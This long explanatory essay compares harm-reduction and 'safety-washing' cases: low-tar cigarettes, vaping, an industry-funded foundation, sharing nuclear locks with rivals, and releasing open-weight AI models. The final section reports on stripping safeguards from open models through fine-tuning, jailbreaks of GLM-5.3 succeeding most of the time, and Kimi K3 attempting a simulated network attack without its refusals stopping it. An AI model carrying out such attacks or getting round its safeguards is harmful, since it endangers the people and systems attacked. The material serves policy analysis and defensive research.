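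People smoke largely for the nicotine, and when a cigarette gives them less of it they adjust, often without noticing. They take bigger puffs, puff more often, inhale more deeply or smoke more cigarettes. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so a smoker who gets back the missing nicotine gets back the tar as well. If the holes dilute the smoke by a fraction d, the smoker can make up for it by enlarging each puff by

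d / (1 − d)

This is the break-even formula for safety advice with d in place of r, so puffs that are 67% bigger cancel out 40% dilution. The National Cancer Institute gives these examples:

| Brand | Air in each machine puff | Puff that delivers as much smoke as 35 ml undiluted |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro (full flavour) | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
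| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Smokers were already close to some of these figures. Across 32 studies, they took an average puff of 43 ml and waited an average of 34 seconds between puffs, compared with 58 seconds for the machine. At that rate, a smoker draws about twice as much through the cigarette each minute as the machine did.

Nobody comfortably takes a 206 ml puff, so smokers of the lowest-tar brands had to compensate in other ways, such as covering the holes. Manufacturers put the holes 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end, where the machine's holder left them open but lips and fingers could easily block them. On one 4 mg cigarette, blocking half the holes raised the tar yield by 60%, and blocking all of them nearly tripled it. Blocking mattered much less for Marlboro Light, the best-selling light brand. Its smokers took in about the same amount of carbon monoxide whether or not they covered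 some of the holes, presumably because the holes diluted the smoke less.

The low scores weren't due to a lack of nicotine in the tobacco either. Brands that scored 0.1 mg of nicotine on the machine contained 8.7 to 11.2 mg, while the average American cigarette contained 10.2 mg.

Cigarette companies knew this before outside researchers did. In 1975 a Philip Morris study of actual smokers found that Marlboro and Marlboro Lights delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine. David Burns, the senior scientific editor of Monograph 13, told CancerNetwork that ventilation had given the industry "the perfect cigarette", which it could advertise as low in tar but which still satisfied smokers. In 1983 Neal Benowitz and colleagues, who were outside the industry, measured nicotine intake from smokers' blood and found that smokers of low-yield brands did not take in less nicotine.

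Studies in several populations did find less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands than among other smokers. But those people were more worried about their health. If they later quit or cut down and researchers did not check again, the researchers would have credited the cigarettes with the lower risk. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides any harm from people smoking more after they switch.

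Two very large American Cancer Society studies, run more than twenty years apart, suggest that the apparent benefit was an illusion. Participants in the second study smoked cigarettes with far lower tar scores but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes they smoked and for how long. A comparison between two generations can't isolate the effect of cigarette design, but a large benefit should have been visible. The National Cancer Institute left open the possibility that people who had only ever smoked low-tar cigarettes do somewhat better, because lung cancer deaths at younger ages in Britain had changed.

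### Switching instead of quitting

If low-tar cigarettes were no safer than regular ones, r was close to zero, and the advice to switch would have been useless rather than harmful. It did harm if it kept people smoking who would otherwise have quit. The extra acts could then be the additional years these people smoked, whereas critics in the drug cases worried mostly about extra injecting or larger doses.

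*Public Understanding of Risk and Reasons for Smoking Low-Yield Products* (Weinstein, 2001) reports that 44% of smokers in a 1987 national survey had at some time switched to a low-tar or low-nicotine brand to reduce their health risks. In a later survey, about 40% of light smokers and 60% of ultra-light smokers said they had chosen these cigarettes to cut the risks "without having to give up smoking". Smokers relied on the label more than on the test behind it. Only 3% could state their brand's tar yield to within 2 mg, and fewer than one in ten thought a single light cigarette delivered as much tar as a regular one.

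It is harder to establish whether these people would otherwise have quit. A 1986 national study of Americans who had ever smoked found that those who used low-yield brands were less likely to have quit. Light cigarettes may have kept them smoking, or people who had tried and failed to quit may have been more likely to switch. A study of US Air Force trainees avoids part of this problem because the Air Force made all of them stop smoking during basic training. A year after researchers enrolled them, 12.5% of those who had previously switched for health reasons were still not smoking, compared with 11.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

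Weinstein infers that switching weakened the motivation to quit, because switchers were more concerned about their health and should have quit at higher rates. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since no experiment randomly assigned smokers to go without light cigarettes. The companies' own research gives it some support. A 1977 Brown & Williamson document, quoted in material published by the Senate Commerce Committee, described recent switchers as people who lowered their tar and nicotine "instead of quitting".

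The belief persisted. *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke*, a much later American study, found that 43% of smokers in a telephone sample had at some time changed brand or style to reduce their health risk, almost the same share as in 1987.

### United States v. Philip Morris

The US government sued the major cigarette companies under civil racketeering law, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them on August 17, 2006. She found that they had distorted the truth about light and low-tar cigarettes to discourage smokers from quitting (CNNMoney, 2006). According to the extracts in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *“Light” and “Low-Tar” Cigarettes* (2010), the companies had known for decades that these products offered no clear health benefit. Kessler banned them from using descriptors that falsely implied a cigarette was less harmful.

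Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Their researchers had worked on filters that removed particular toxins and on catalysts that reduced carcinogens in smoke. According to the National Cancer Institute, the companies could not advertise a really safer cigarette without admitting that their existing ones caused disease, which they denied. So a company could have a motive to reassure smokers but none to sell them safer cigarettes, even without a plan to suppress safer designs.

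Regulators were slow to correct the error. The Federal Trade Commission's 1966 guidance allowed companies to state tar and nicotine yields if they used its method. The commission withdrew the guidance in 2008, twenty-five years after Benowitz's blood tests. A federal ban on misleading terms such as "light" took effect in June 2010. The companies appealed Kessler's order to publish corrective statements, and the newspaper and television versions did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

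The episode is an unusually well-documented case of sellers legitimizing a harmful product. The companies' advertising drew much of its credibility from a government test and from health authorities' earlier support for low-tar cigarettes. Critics of AI companies use the word "safety-washing" for similar attempts to reassure people with safety work. Monograph 13 is as cautious here as the Institute of Medicine. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a product reduces harm, and calls for evidence of both what users take in and how it affects their bodies.

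### Does vaping help people stop smoking?

An electronic cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine into a vapour, which the user inhales. It can satisfy a smoker's craving for nicotine without burning tobacco, so a regulated device delivers much less of the chemicals that make smoking deadly. Low-tar cigarettes still burned tobacco, and their smoke was as dangerous as before once smokers inhaled more of it to compensate.

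Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, keeps a running review of vaping as a way to quit. The August 2026 update covers 80 studies with 29,861 adults who smoked. According to Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, 8 to 10 of every 100 people who use nicotine vapes to quit succeed for at least six months. The review compares them with three alternatives:

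| Alternative | Studies (people) | People who quit, per 100 | Certainty that vapes do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum | 11 (4,114) | 6 | High |
| Vapes without nicotine | 7 (1,918) | 6 | Moderate |
| Behavioural support only, or no support | 11 (7,214) | 5 | Low |

About four more people per 100 quit with vapes than with nicotine replacement, according to the figures in Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods*. The comparison between vapes and nothing has a low rating mainly because participants knew whether they had been given a vape, and those who got nothing may have tried less hard to quit. Even with vapes, about nine in ten people still smoke or have gone back to it.

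In one of the larger trials, Peter Hajek, a co-author of the Cochrane review, and colleagues recruited 886 smokers through English stop-smoking services. They published the results in 2019. They randomly assigned each person to a vape starter kit or to up to three months of nicotine replacement products of their choice, and both groups had weekly counselling for at least four weeks. After a year, 18.0% of the vape group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. The researchers checked claims of abstinence with a breath test for carbon monoxide. Both rates are higher than Cochrane's averages, probably because these people had sought help and received regular support.

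Some pharmacists think the headline comparison overstates the advantage of vapes. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) that the trials used varied forms of nicotine replacement. They do not establish that vapes beat the best version, a patch plus a faster-acting product with counselling. John Britton, an epidemiologist, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated review looking at vaping for smoking cessation* (2026) that stop-smoking services should promote vaping as an option.

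### Young people who never smoked

Trials that recruit smokers can't measure the harm to people who would never have used nicotine without vapes. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the Cochrane review's senior author, told HealthDay (2026) that this harm is the primary concern about e-cigarettes.

Vaping may lead some young people to smoke. In 2017 Samir Soneji and colleagues pooled nine studies that followed young people who had not smoked. About 30% of those who had tried vaping went on to try a cigarette, compared with 8% of those who had not. Some of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but no adjustment can fully rule out that teenagers who are willing to vape are also more willing to smoke.

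Trends in the United States suggest that vaping did not draw large numbers of teenagers into smoking. In the government's annual youth survey, the share of high-school students who had vaped in the past month reached 27.5% in 2019 and fell to 7.8% by 2024. Over the same years, past-month smoking fell from 5.8% to 1.7%. If vaping had a large effect, smoking should have risen, or at least stopped falling, after vaping surged. A smaller effect is still possible, and many of those who vaped became dependent on nicotine whether or not they ever smoked.

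A rough calculation shows how many new vapers would cancel the benefit. It assumes that long-term vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking, though nobody has followed vapers for a lifetime. If 100 smokers are given vapes and 10 of them quit smoking but vape permanently, the remaining harm equals that of 90.5 smokers (90 + 10 × 0.05). With patches, 94 would still be smoking, so vapes prevent the harm of a further 3.5 smokers. It would take 70 new vapers who would otherwise have avoided nicotine to cancel that benefit. But if vaping led one in ten of them to smoke, about 24 would be enough (3.5 ÷ 0.145). The balance therefore depends much more on how many young vapers go on to smoke than on how many young people vape.

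The calculation also assumes that everyone who fails to quit ends up no better or worse off. Some may smoke less while they vape, and others may put off another attempt to quit, as smokers of light cigarettes apparently did.

### Why vapes did better

The tar test measured what a machine inhaled, but few people puffed the way the machine did. Vaping researchers measure whether people have stopped smoking, and the better trials confirm this with chemical tests. Puffing harder doesn't make that measure misleading. However, six months without cigarettes doesn't measure disease, and the trials tested regulated products, while many vapes on sale don't meet the same standards.

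It also mattered who did the measuring, but public backing was not enough to make a test reliable. Cancer Research UK and the US National Institutes of Health pay for the Cochrane review and had no part in the decision to publish. The tar test also had the backing of a public regulator, but the regulator relied on settings that industry researchers had chosen, and manufacturers designed cigarettes to score well on them. An outside auditor of an AI developer's own safety tests could make the same mistake by checking that the developer ran them correctly but not whether they resemble real use.

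The third difference was whether smokers gave up the old product. A smoker who moved to Marlboro Lights was still buying cigarettes, often from the same company, and had less reason to quit. A smoker who moves entirely to vaping has stopped smoking, though the nicotine habit often continues. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) reports that 54% of people who used vapes to quit were still vaping at six months. In Hajek's trial, 80% of the successful quitters in the vape group were still vaping after a year, compared with 9% still using nicotine replacement in the other group. That is a poor result if the goal is to end addiction, but probably a large improvement in terms of disease and death.

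Smokers once overestimated the safety of light cigarettes, but many adults now overestimate the harm of vaping. In a survey that the charity Action on Smoking and Health published in July 2026, 54% of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking. This belief can discourage smokers from switching to a product that would help them.

### Philip Morris and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

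In September 2017 Philip Morris International, one of the world's largest cigarette companies, announced that it would give about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation would pay for research on reducing the harm from smoking. Its first president, Derek Yach, had worked at the World Health Organization (WHO) while governments were negotiating its tobacco treaty.

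The foundation's supporters argued for accepting the money because smoking kills millions of people a year and more research could help smokers quit or switch sooner. They also argued that the foundation's rules dealt with the conflict of interest. According to the trade magazine Tobacco Asia, the rules gave the company no role in governance or funding decisions, and the foundation would set its own research agenda, own its data and be free to publish. The foundation also said it was looking for other donors.

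WHO (2017) refused to work with it, citing the UN General Assembly's recognition of a "fundamental conflict of interest" between the tobacco industry and public health. The WHO FCTC Secretariat, which administers the tobacco treaty, questioned whether an organisation that would reportedly get almost $1 billion from a single cigarette company could be called "independent". It also stressed that Yach did not speak for the treaty, which hundreds of people had shaped.

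Rules of this kind can protect the findings of an individual study, but the company can still benefit when respected researchers take its money, and it can still point to the foundation while it goes on selling cigarettes. The Wire reported that the foundation would not say whether Philip Morris should stop making cigarettes. That refusal is damaging because one would expect an organisation devoted to ending smoking to have an answer, and Philip Morris was the one company it was well placed to press. Tobacco Tactics' critical profile, *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, treats the claim of independence as the foundation's main message.

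If public health bodies avoid all industry-funded work, they may dismiss accurate findings about products that help smokers, and they give up any influence they might have had over the company's research. But public and charitable money paid for the review that established that vapes help people quit, so that evidence did not require a partnership of this kind.

The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024. WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) repeated that WHO would not work with the foundation and urged governments not to either.

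## Sharing nuclear safety technology with rival states

People who smoke or inject drugs take most of the risk themselves, whereas if a nuclear weapon goes off by accident or a rogue officer fires one, most of the dead will be people who had no say in whether it existed. The United States has faced this danger from countries it distrusted and whose weapons it opposed. Its position resembled conditional safety advice: countries should not build nuclear weapons, but those that have them should make sure nobody can set one off without authority.

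*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when governments go beyond advice and share safety technology with rivals. It compares cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding's key factors were the complexity of the technology and the level of trust between the two sides. A simple idea can be shared in a speech, but sharing a complex device requires experts from both sides to work closely together, and each side risks exposing secrets.

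### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), a New York Times article, describes it as essentially a switch in the firing circuit. The correct code starts a timer for arming and detonation. Most switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong attempts, and some set off a small explosion that wrecks the warhead. The difficult part is burying the switch deep enough in the weapon that a thief can't bypass it.

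Permissive action links (PALs) are awkward to share. The principle can be explained in a paragraph, but an engineer who advises on where to put the switch in a warhead has to discuss how the warhead is built.

A permissive action link (PAL) helps prevent thieves or disobedient personnel from detonating a weapon, but it doesn't protect against crashes and fires. Engineers reduce those risks in other ways, such as using explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. A PAL also doesn't restrain a government that means to use its weapons, because the government has the code.

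### The argument from catastrophic third-party harm

A country that refuses to help secure a rival's nuclear weapons, in order to punish the rival for building them, mostly endangers other people, possibly including its own citizens. Opponents of needle exchanges can say that people who inject drugs chose the risk, but the inhabitants of a city destroyed by a stolen warhead would not have chosen it.

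Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Sanger and Broad that "anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this" technology, and his examples included Iran. Four American military officers on a fellowship at Harvard made a more cautious case in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996). They argued that an accidental detonation could kill millions of people and that a nuclear-armed neighbour might mistake it for an attack. But they would consider helping a state only after it had acquired the bomb and other options had failed.

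The size of the harm does not settle the question, because the break-even formula, g < r / (1 − r), does not include the harm per act. The threshold is the same for a catastrophe as for a minor injury. The more terrible a nuclear explosion would be, the greater both the benefit of locks and the harm from any extra weapons that the offer of locks encourages, in the same proportion.

A government may spend too little on safety if foreigners would suffer much of the damage, which leaves more for outside help to improve. The risk to third parties also means that outsiders can't refine their policy by trial and error. Researchers could judge needle exchanges by counting infections, but it would be unacceptable to wait for nuclear explosions to find out whether a policy on nuclear locks had failed.

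### What the United States shared and withheld

The best-known American offer came two months after the Cuban missile crisis. On 19 December 1962 John McNaughton, an aide to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, described the PAL in general terms at a symposium at the University of Michigan. The speech was public, but the Kennedy administration meant it for the Soviet Union. American scientists reportedly explained the system to Soviet colleagues the next year at a Pugwash arms control conference in Dubrovnik.

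Frketic and colleagues quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell on the administration's reasons. The Soviet Union had not put its missile forces on full alert during the crisis, and American officials thought one reason was that Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their own control procedures. The administration apparently believed that firm civilian control in Moscow would benefit both countries.

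The Soviet Union later showed less interest, and did not respond when American negotiators were ready to say more about PALs during the talks that led to a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Cooperation became much closer after the Soviet Union collapsed. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States made $1.27 billion available between 1992 and 1995, partly to store and dismantle weapons in Russia and other former Soviet states. Dismantling weapons, unlike locking them, reduces their number as well as the risk of unauthorised use.

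In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share permissive action links (PALs) with China. Its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked. The two countries were already cooperating on less sensitive matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) traces joint work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety to the years after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had reason to worry about control of its weapons, since its defence minister, Lin Biao, had reportedly tried to overthrow Mao Zedong in 1971.

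Ding's factors fit the difference between the two decisions. The earliest PALs were little more than locks, and McNaughton shared only the general idea. Later versions added encryption and defences against tampering, so useful help would have meant sharing more detail. But the United States also probably had more to gain from Soviet locks in 1962, when it had just come close to war with its most powerful enemy, than it later had from Chinese ones.

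Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Clinton administration debated sharing security techniques, but hoped that Pakistan would give up the weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that the Taliban would try to seize Pakistan's weapons. Over the next six years the Bush administration spent almost $100 million on a classified programme to help secure the arsenal. The programme trained Pakistani staff and supplied fencing, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. It also paid for a training centre that was still far from complete in late 2007.

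The administration withheld PALs from Pakistan after a legal analysis found that aiding the country's weapons programme, even with protective gear, would violate American and international law. Some officials also feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons, while the Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch". Rumours that the United States had supplied PALs anyway began in 2003, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), a blog post, treats Sanger and Broad's report as conclusive evidence that it had not.

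### The arguments against sharing

Helping a state secure its nuclear weapons can look like a reward for building them. Frketic and colleagues reply that governments commit to nuclear programmes, at enormous cost, long before anyone offers them safety assistance. Pakistan's history supports this argument. Pakistan lost American military and financial aid over its programme in 1990 but tested weapons eight years later. The security assistance was also small, at about 1% of the roughly $10 billion in known American aid to Pakistan in the six years after September 11.

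This reply works less well for a government that has not yet decided. Under Agnew's rule, it would know in advance that help was coming. The locks alone may not tempt it much, but the promise of them would make the threat of isolation less credible. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, Feaver and Niou (1996) used formal models to compare condemning a new nuclear state, attacking it and helping it. They argued that the right choice depends partly on how close the state is to deploying weapons and on its size, friendliness and tolerance for risk. They also identified a risk in refusing help, since a defiant state becomes more likely to build an unsafe arsenal when other countries deny it critical materials.

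The legal objection rests on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also forbids them from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire such weapons or control over them. Under the treaty, only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states, so Pakistan is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons. Steven Miller, a security scholar at Harvard, concluded that sharing weapons information or technology with such a state would breach the treaty even if the only motive were safety.

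Frketic and colleagues answer that locks don't help anyone make or acquire a weapon, and that improving a state's control over weapons it already has differs from transferring control. This reading of the treaty's purpose is reasonable and easily covers a fence around a bunker. It is harder to apply to a part inside a warhead, because fitting the part may mean changing the weapon's design. The ban on helping non-nuclear states does not cover China, and officials cited concerns about secrecy and better warheads when they refused to help it.

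Safety measures could also make a government more willing to assemble its weapons, move them into the field or put them on alert, much as naloxone might lead some drug users to take larger doses. Frketic and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which the Kennedy administration's reasoning illustrates. If weak control procedures had discouraged Soviet leaders from ordering a full alert in 1962, better locks would have removed one reason not to order it.

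Suppose a state keeps its nuclear weapons in parts, then decides to keep them assembled because it has acquired a lock that removes 90% of the risk of unauthorised use. That risk still rises if an assembled weapon without a lock is more than ten times as likely to be used without authorisation as one in parts. The lock also does not reduce the danger of deliberate use. If deliberate use accounts for 90% of the total danger, a 10% increase in that danger cancels out a 90% cut in the rest.

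A supporter of sharing can reply that governments deploy weapons because they fear their enemies, and that a locked weapon in the field is safer than an unlocked one. For example, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes Khalid Kidwai, who formerly ran the military body in charge of Pakistan's arsenal, explaining the short-range Nasr missile as a response to Indian ideas about a limited conventional war. The reply is plausible if the state would deploy its weapons with or without locks, but outsiders can't easily know that.

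An adviser can also recommend precautions that reduce readiness. For example, keeping weapons in parts requires no secret technology and makes a hasty launch harder. But the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) says that nuclear material may be easier to steal from an unassembled weapon.

The remaining objection is that sharing reveals the helper's own designs. Agnew called the claim that lock technology had to stay classified "nonsense". A more careful reply is that the helper can explain the principles and leave the engineering to the recipient. This reveals little, but it may not be enough for a complex device. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* applies the same lesson to proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI". For an AI developer, explaining the idea of such a lock to a rival would be safer than helping to build one into the rival's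 model.

Recipients also worry about revealing secrets. Pakistani officials were often reluctant to show Americans how or where they used the equipment, because they did not want to reveal the locations of their weapons or how much bomb fuel they were producing.

### Separating help from approval

American officials tried to help without endorsing the weapons. McNaughton's speech let the Soviet Union learn about PALs without a formal agreement. In Pakistan, the United States paid for training and security equipment but kept its technology out of the warheads. The money came from secret parts of the federal budget, which avoided a public signal of approval but made it harder for outsiders to check whether the programme worked. The New York Times knew about the programme for more than three years but delayed publishing at the White House's request.

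Starting in the early 1970s, French scientists described their warhead designs to American scientists, who indicated whether the French were on the right track. The Americans called this "negative guidance" or "twenty questions", and it allowed them to avoid stating secret design information themselves.

The wider cooperation with France covered safety and security, but it also extended to smaller warheads, missile guidance and targeting. Rules about how scientists talk do not limit what they help to build, so a government that wants to assist only with safety has to restrict the subjects as well. Some subjects, such as the design of a warhead's firing circuit, concern both safety and performance.

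### Did the help change behaviour?

Frketic and colleagues call past assistance successful because there had been no accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. This is weak evidence, because China had no such detonation either, even though the United States had refused to share permissive action links (PALs) with it. Even thirty years without a detonation in a given country would be statistically compatible with an annual risk of nearly 10%. In one close call, an American bomber crashed in North Carolina and five of the six devices needed for a nuclear detonation were triggered.

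It is easier to find out whether a rival installed locks than whether sharing prevented accidents. The Soviet Union appears to have put permissive action links (PALs) on its shorter-range nuclear weapons and similar locks on its strategic ones. Marshal Tolubko, who commanded its strategic missile forces, acknowledged in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had received the early American information. This is the best evidence that sharing made a difference, though a government that distrusted its own officers might have developed locks anyway.

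Britain, a close ally, reportedly saw the American PAL and chose not to adopt it. Pakistan did not get the American technology, but former Pakistani military officials told the Congressional Research Service and other interviewers that their country had developed PALs without American help. A government's desire for locks may therefore matter more than its access to another country's technology.

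American officials generally thought Pakistan's nuclear security had improved after 2001, but could see little of it. In 2009 Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, told senators that "we're limited in what we actually know" about the arsenal. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence chief at the Department of Energy, called the aid "money well spent" but conceded that there was little transparency about how Pakistan used it. A former official who had worked on the programme told Sanger and Broad that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". Pakistan also had its own reasons to tighten security after the exposure of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

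The aid did not stop Pakistan's arsenal from growing. The Congressional Research Service put it at about 110 to 130 warheads in 2016, and Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 170 in 2025. Pakistan also developed a battlefield nuclear missile, the Nasr, which it first flight-tested in 2011. Pakistan's rivalry with India is enough to explain these developments, so they don't show that American help emboldened Pakistan. But battlefield weapons could undo some of what the aid achieved, because the fences and surveillance systems that the United States paid for protect a warhead only while it is kept behind them. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate in 2016 that battlefield nuclear weapons "cannot be made as secure" once deployed.

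## Safer ways to release open-weight models

Most of an AI company's safeguards work only while the company controls access to its model. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, close abusers' accounts and repair the model when someone finds a fault. Publishing the weights gives every user a complete copy to run on their own machines, with no account for the company to close. Some companies publish filters alongside the weights, but users can leave them switched off.

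An open-weight release is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work and their owners could share them.

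When developers release a model's weights, only the safeguards built into those weights go with them. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Many of those people may simply dislike being refused. But the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse imagery, has found that offenders prefer open image models because they work offline, where nobody can moderate them.

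### What recent open models can do

The best evidence on the dangers of open-weight models concerns hacking. In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published their results on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

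*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In one, ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tries to turn it into a working attack, with credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

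The other test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This suggests that K3 could successfully attack a small, poorly defended company on its own if someone gave it initial access to the network. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

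Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in Anthropic's tests, the model could build complete attacks without human help, much like Claude Mythos Preview. Because of that ability, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders since April. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on V8 in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at about $1,200.

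Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when customers and lawmakers worry about open ones. But twelve days earlier, CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because attackers rarely disclose their tools, nobody monitors downloaded copies, and a month is a short time. Fasano and colleagues themselves accept that the same abilities can help people defend their systems.

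### From "do not" to "if you do"

In 2023 the Partnership on AI steered developers of the most capable models towards staged or restricted release, which was close to telling them not to publish the weights, at least at first. In 2024 it turned from whether to release models to how, and published guidance on ways the companies that build, host and adapt open models could reduce the risks.

In 2026, Casper and colleagues described 16 unsolved technical problems in five groups. Each problem concerns a precaution that still works, at least partly, after outsiders have the weights. They also checked what developers had published about ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025.

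| Precaution | Unsolved problems | Models, out of 10, whose developers report it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material from training data | 3 | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | 0 |
| Testing a modified version before release | 4 | 1 |
| Staged access | 3 | 0 |
| Tracing copies | 3 | 0 |

On this evidence, few developers were taking most of the precautions. But developers may take precautions without reporting them, and some of the six described their data filtering in only a sentence or two.

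The paper does not advise against release, partly because Casper and colleagues deliberately left out policy and covered only technical safeguards. They also think a good future needs both open and closed models. They warn that some models might enable serious misuse even with safeguards, but they set no threshold above which a developer should withhold a model.

UK AISI's 2025 guide, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, recommends many of the same precautions. The last item on its list is not releasing high-risk systems as open weights, which it calls potentially "a strong defence". But the guide doesn't define "high-risk", so a developer who wants to release can easily conclude that its own model isn't high-risk.

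The advice against release remains, but as one option among many. That change of emphasis could help legitimize release. Casper and colleagues argue that better safeguards would help society gain the benefits of open models "by avoiding backlash". Safeguards that don't work could reduce the backlash just as much, and Casper and colleagues warn researchers to watch for such "safety washing".

### Filtering the training data

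A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may still contain the answers, and further training can bring them out. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so the model never learns it and an attacker has to add it through further training.

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with and some without material related to biological threats in the training data. To remove this material, they flagged suspicious documents with a keyword check, then ran a more thorough classifier on them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filter was deliberately broad, so it also removed many harmless documents.

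The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on biothreat texts for up to 10,000 steps, covering 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). UK AISI reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective against this attack as defences added after training. It also did little damage to the models' other abilities.

The tenfold improvement starts from a very low base. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of further training may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable texts could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the training, though nobody knows how big. O'Brien and colleagues also got around the filter without any training. When they gave a filtered model a relevant textbook or scientific paper, it could answer questions from the text. An open model with a search tool could find such texts itself.

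Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. OpenAI researchers found that their filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for removing a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxic language.

Knowledge of hacking may be especially hard to remove without making a model less useful. A developer can remove most knowledge of virology from a general assistant, and few users will notice. But finding a flaw in software takes much the same knowledge whether one means to fix it or exploit it, and companies want models that are good at programming.

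### Resisting and testing for tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a finished model. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack and adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. In another, called unlearning, the developer trains the model to lose specific knowledge.

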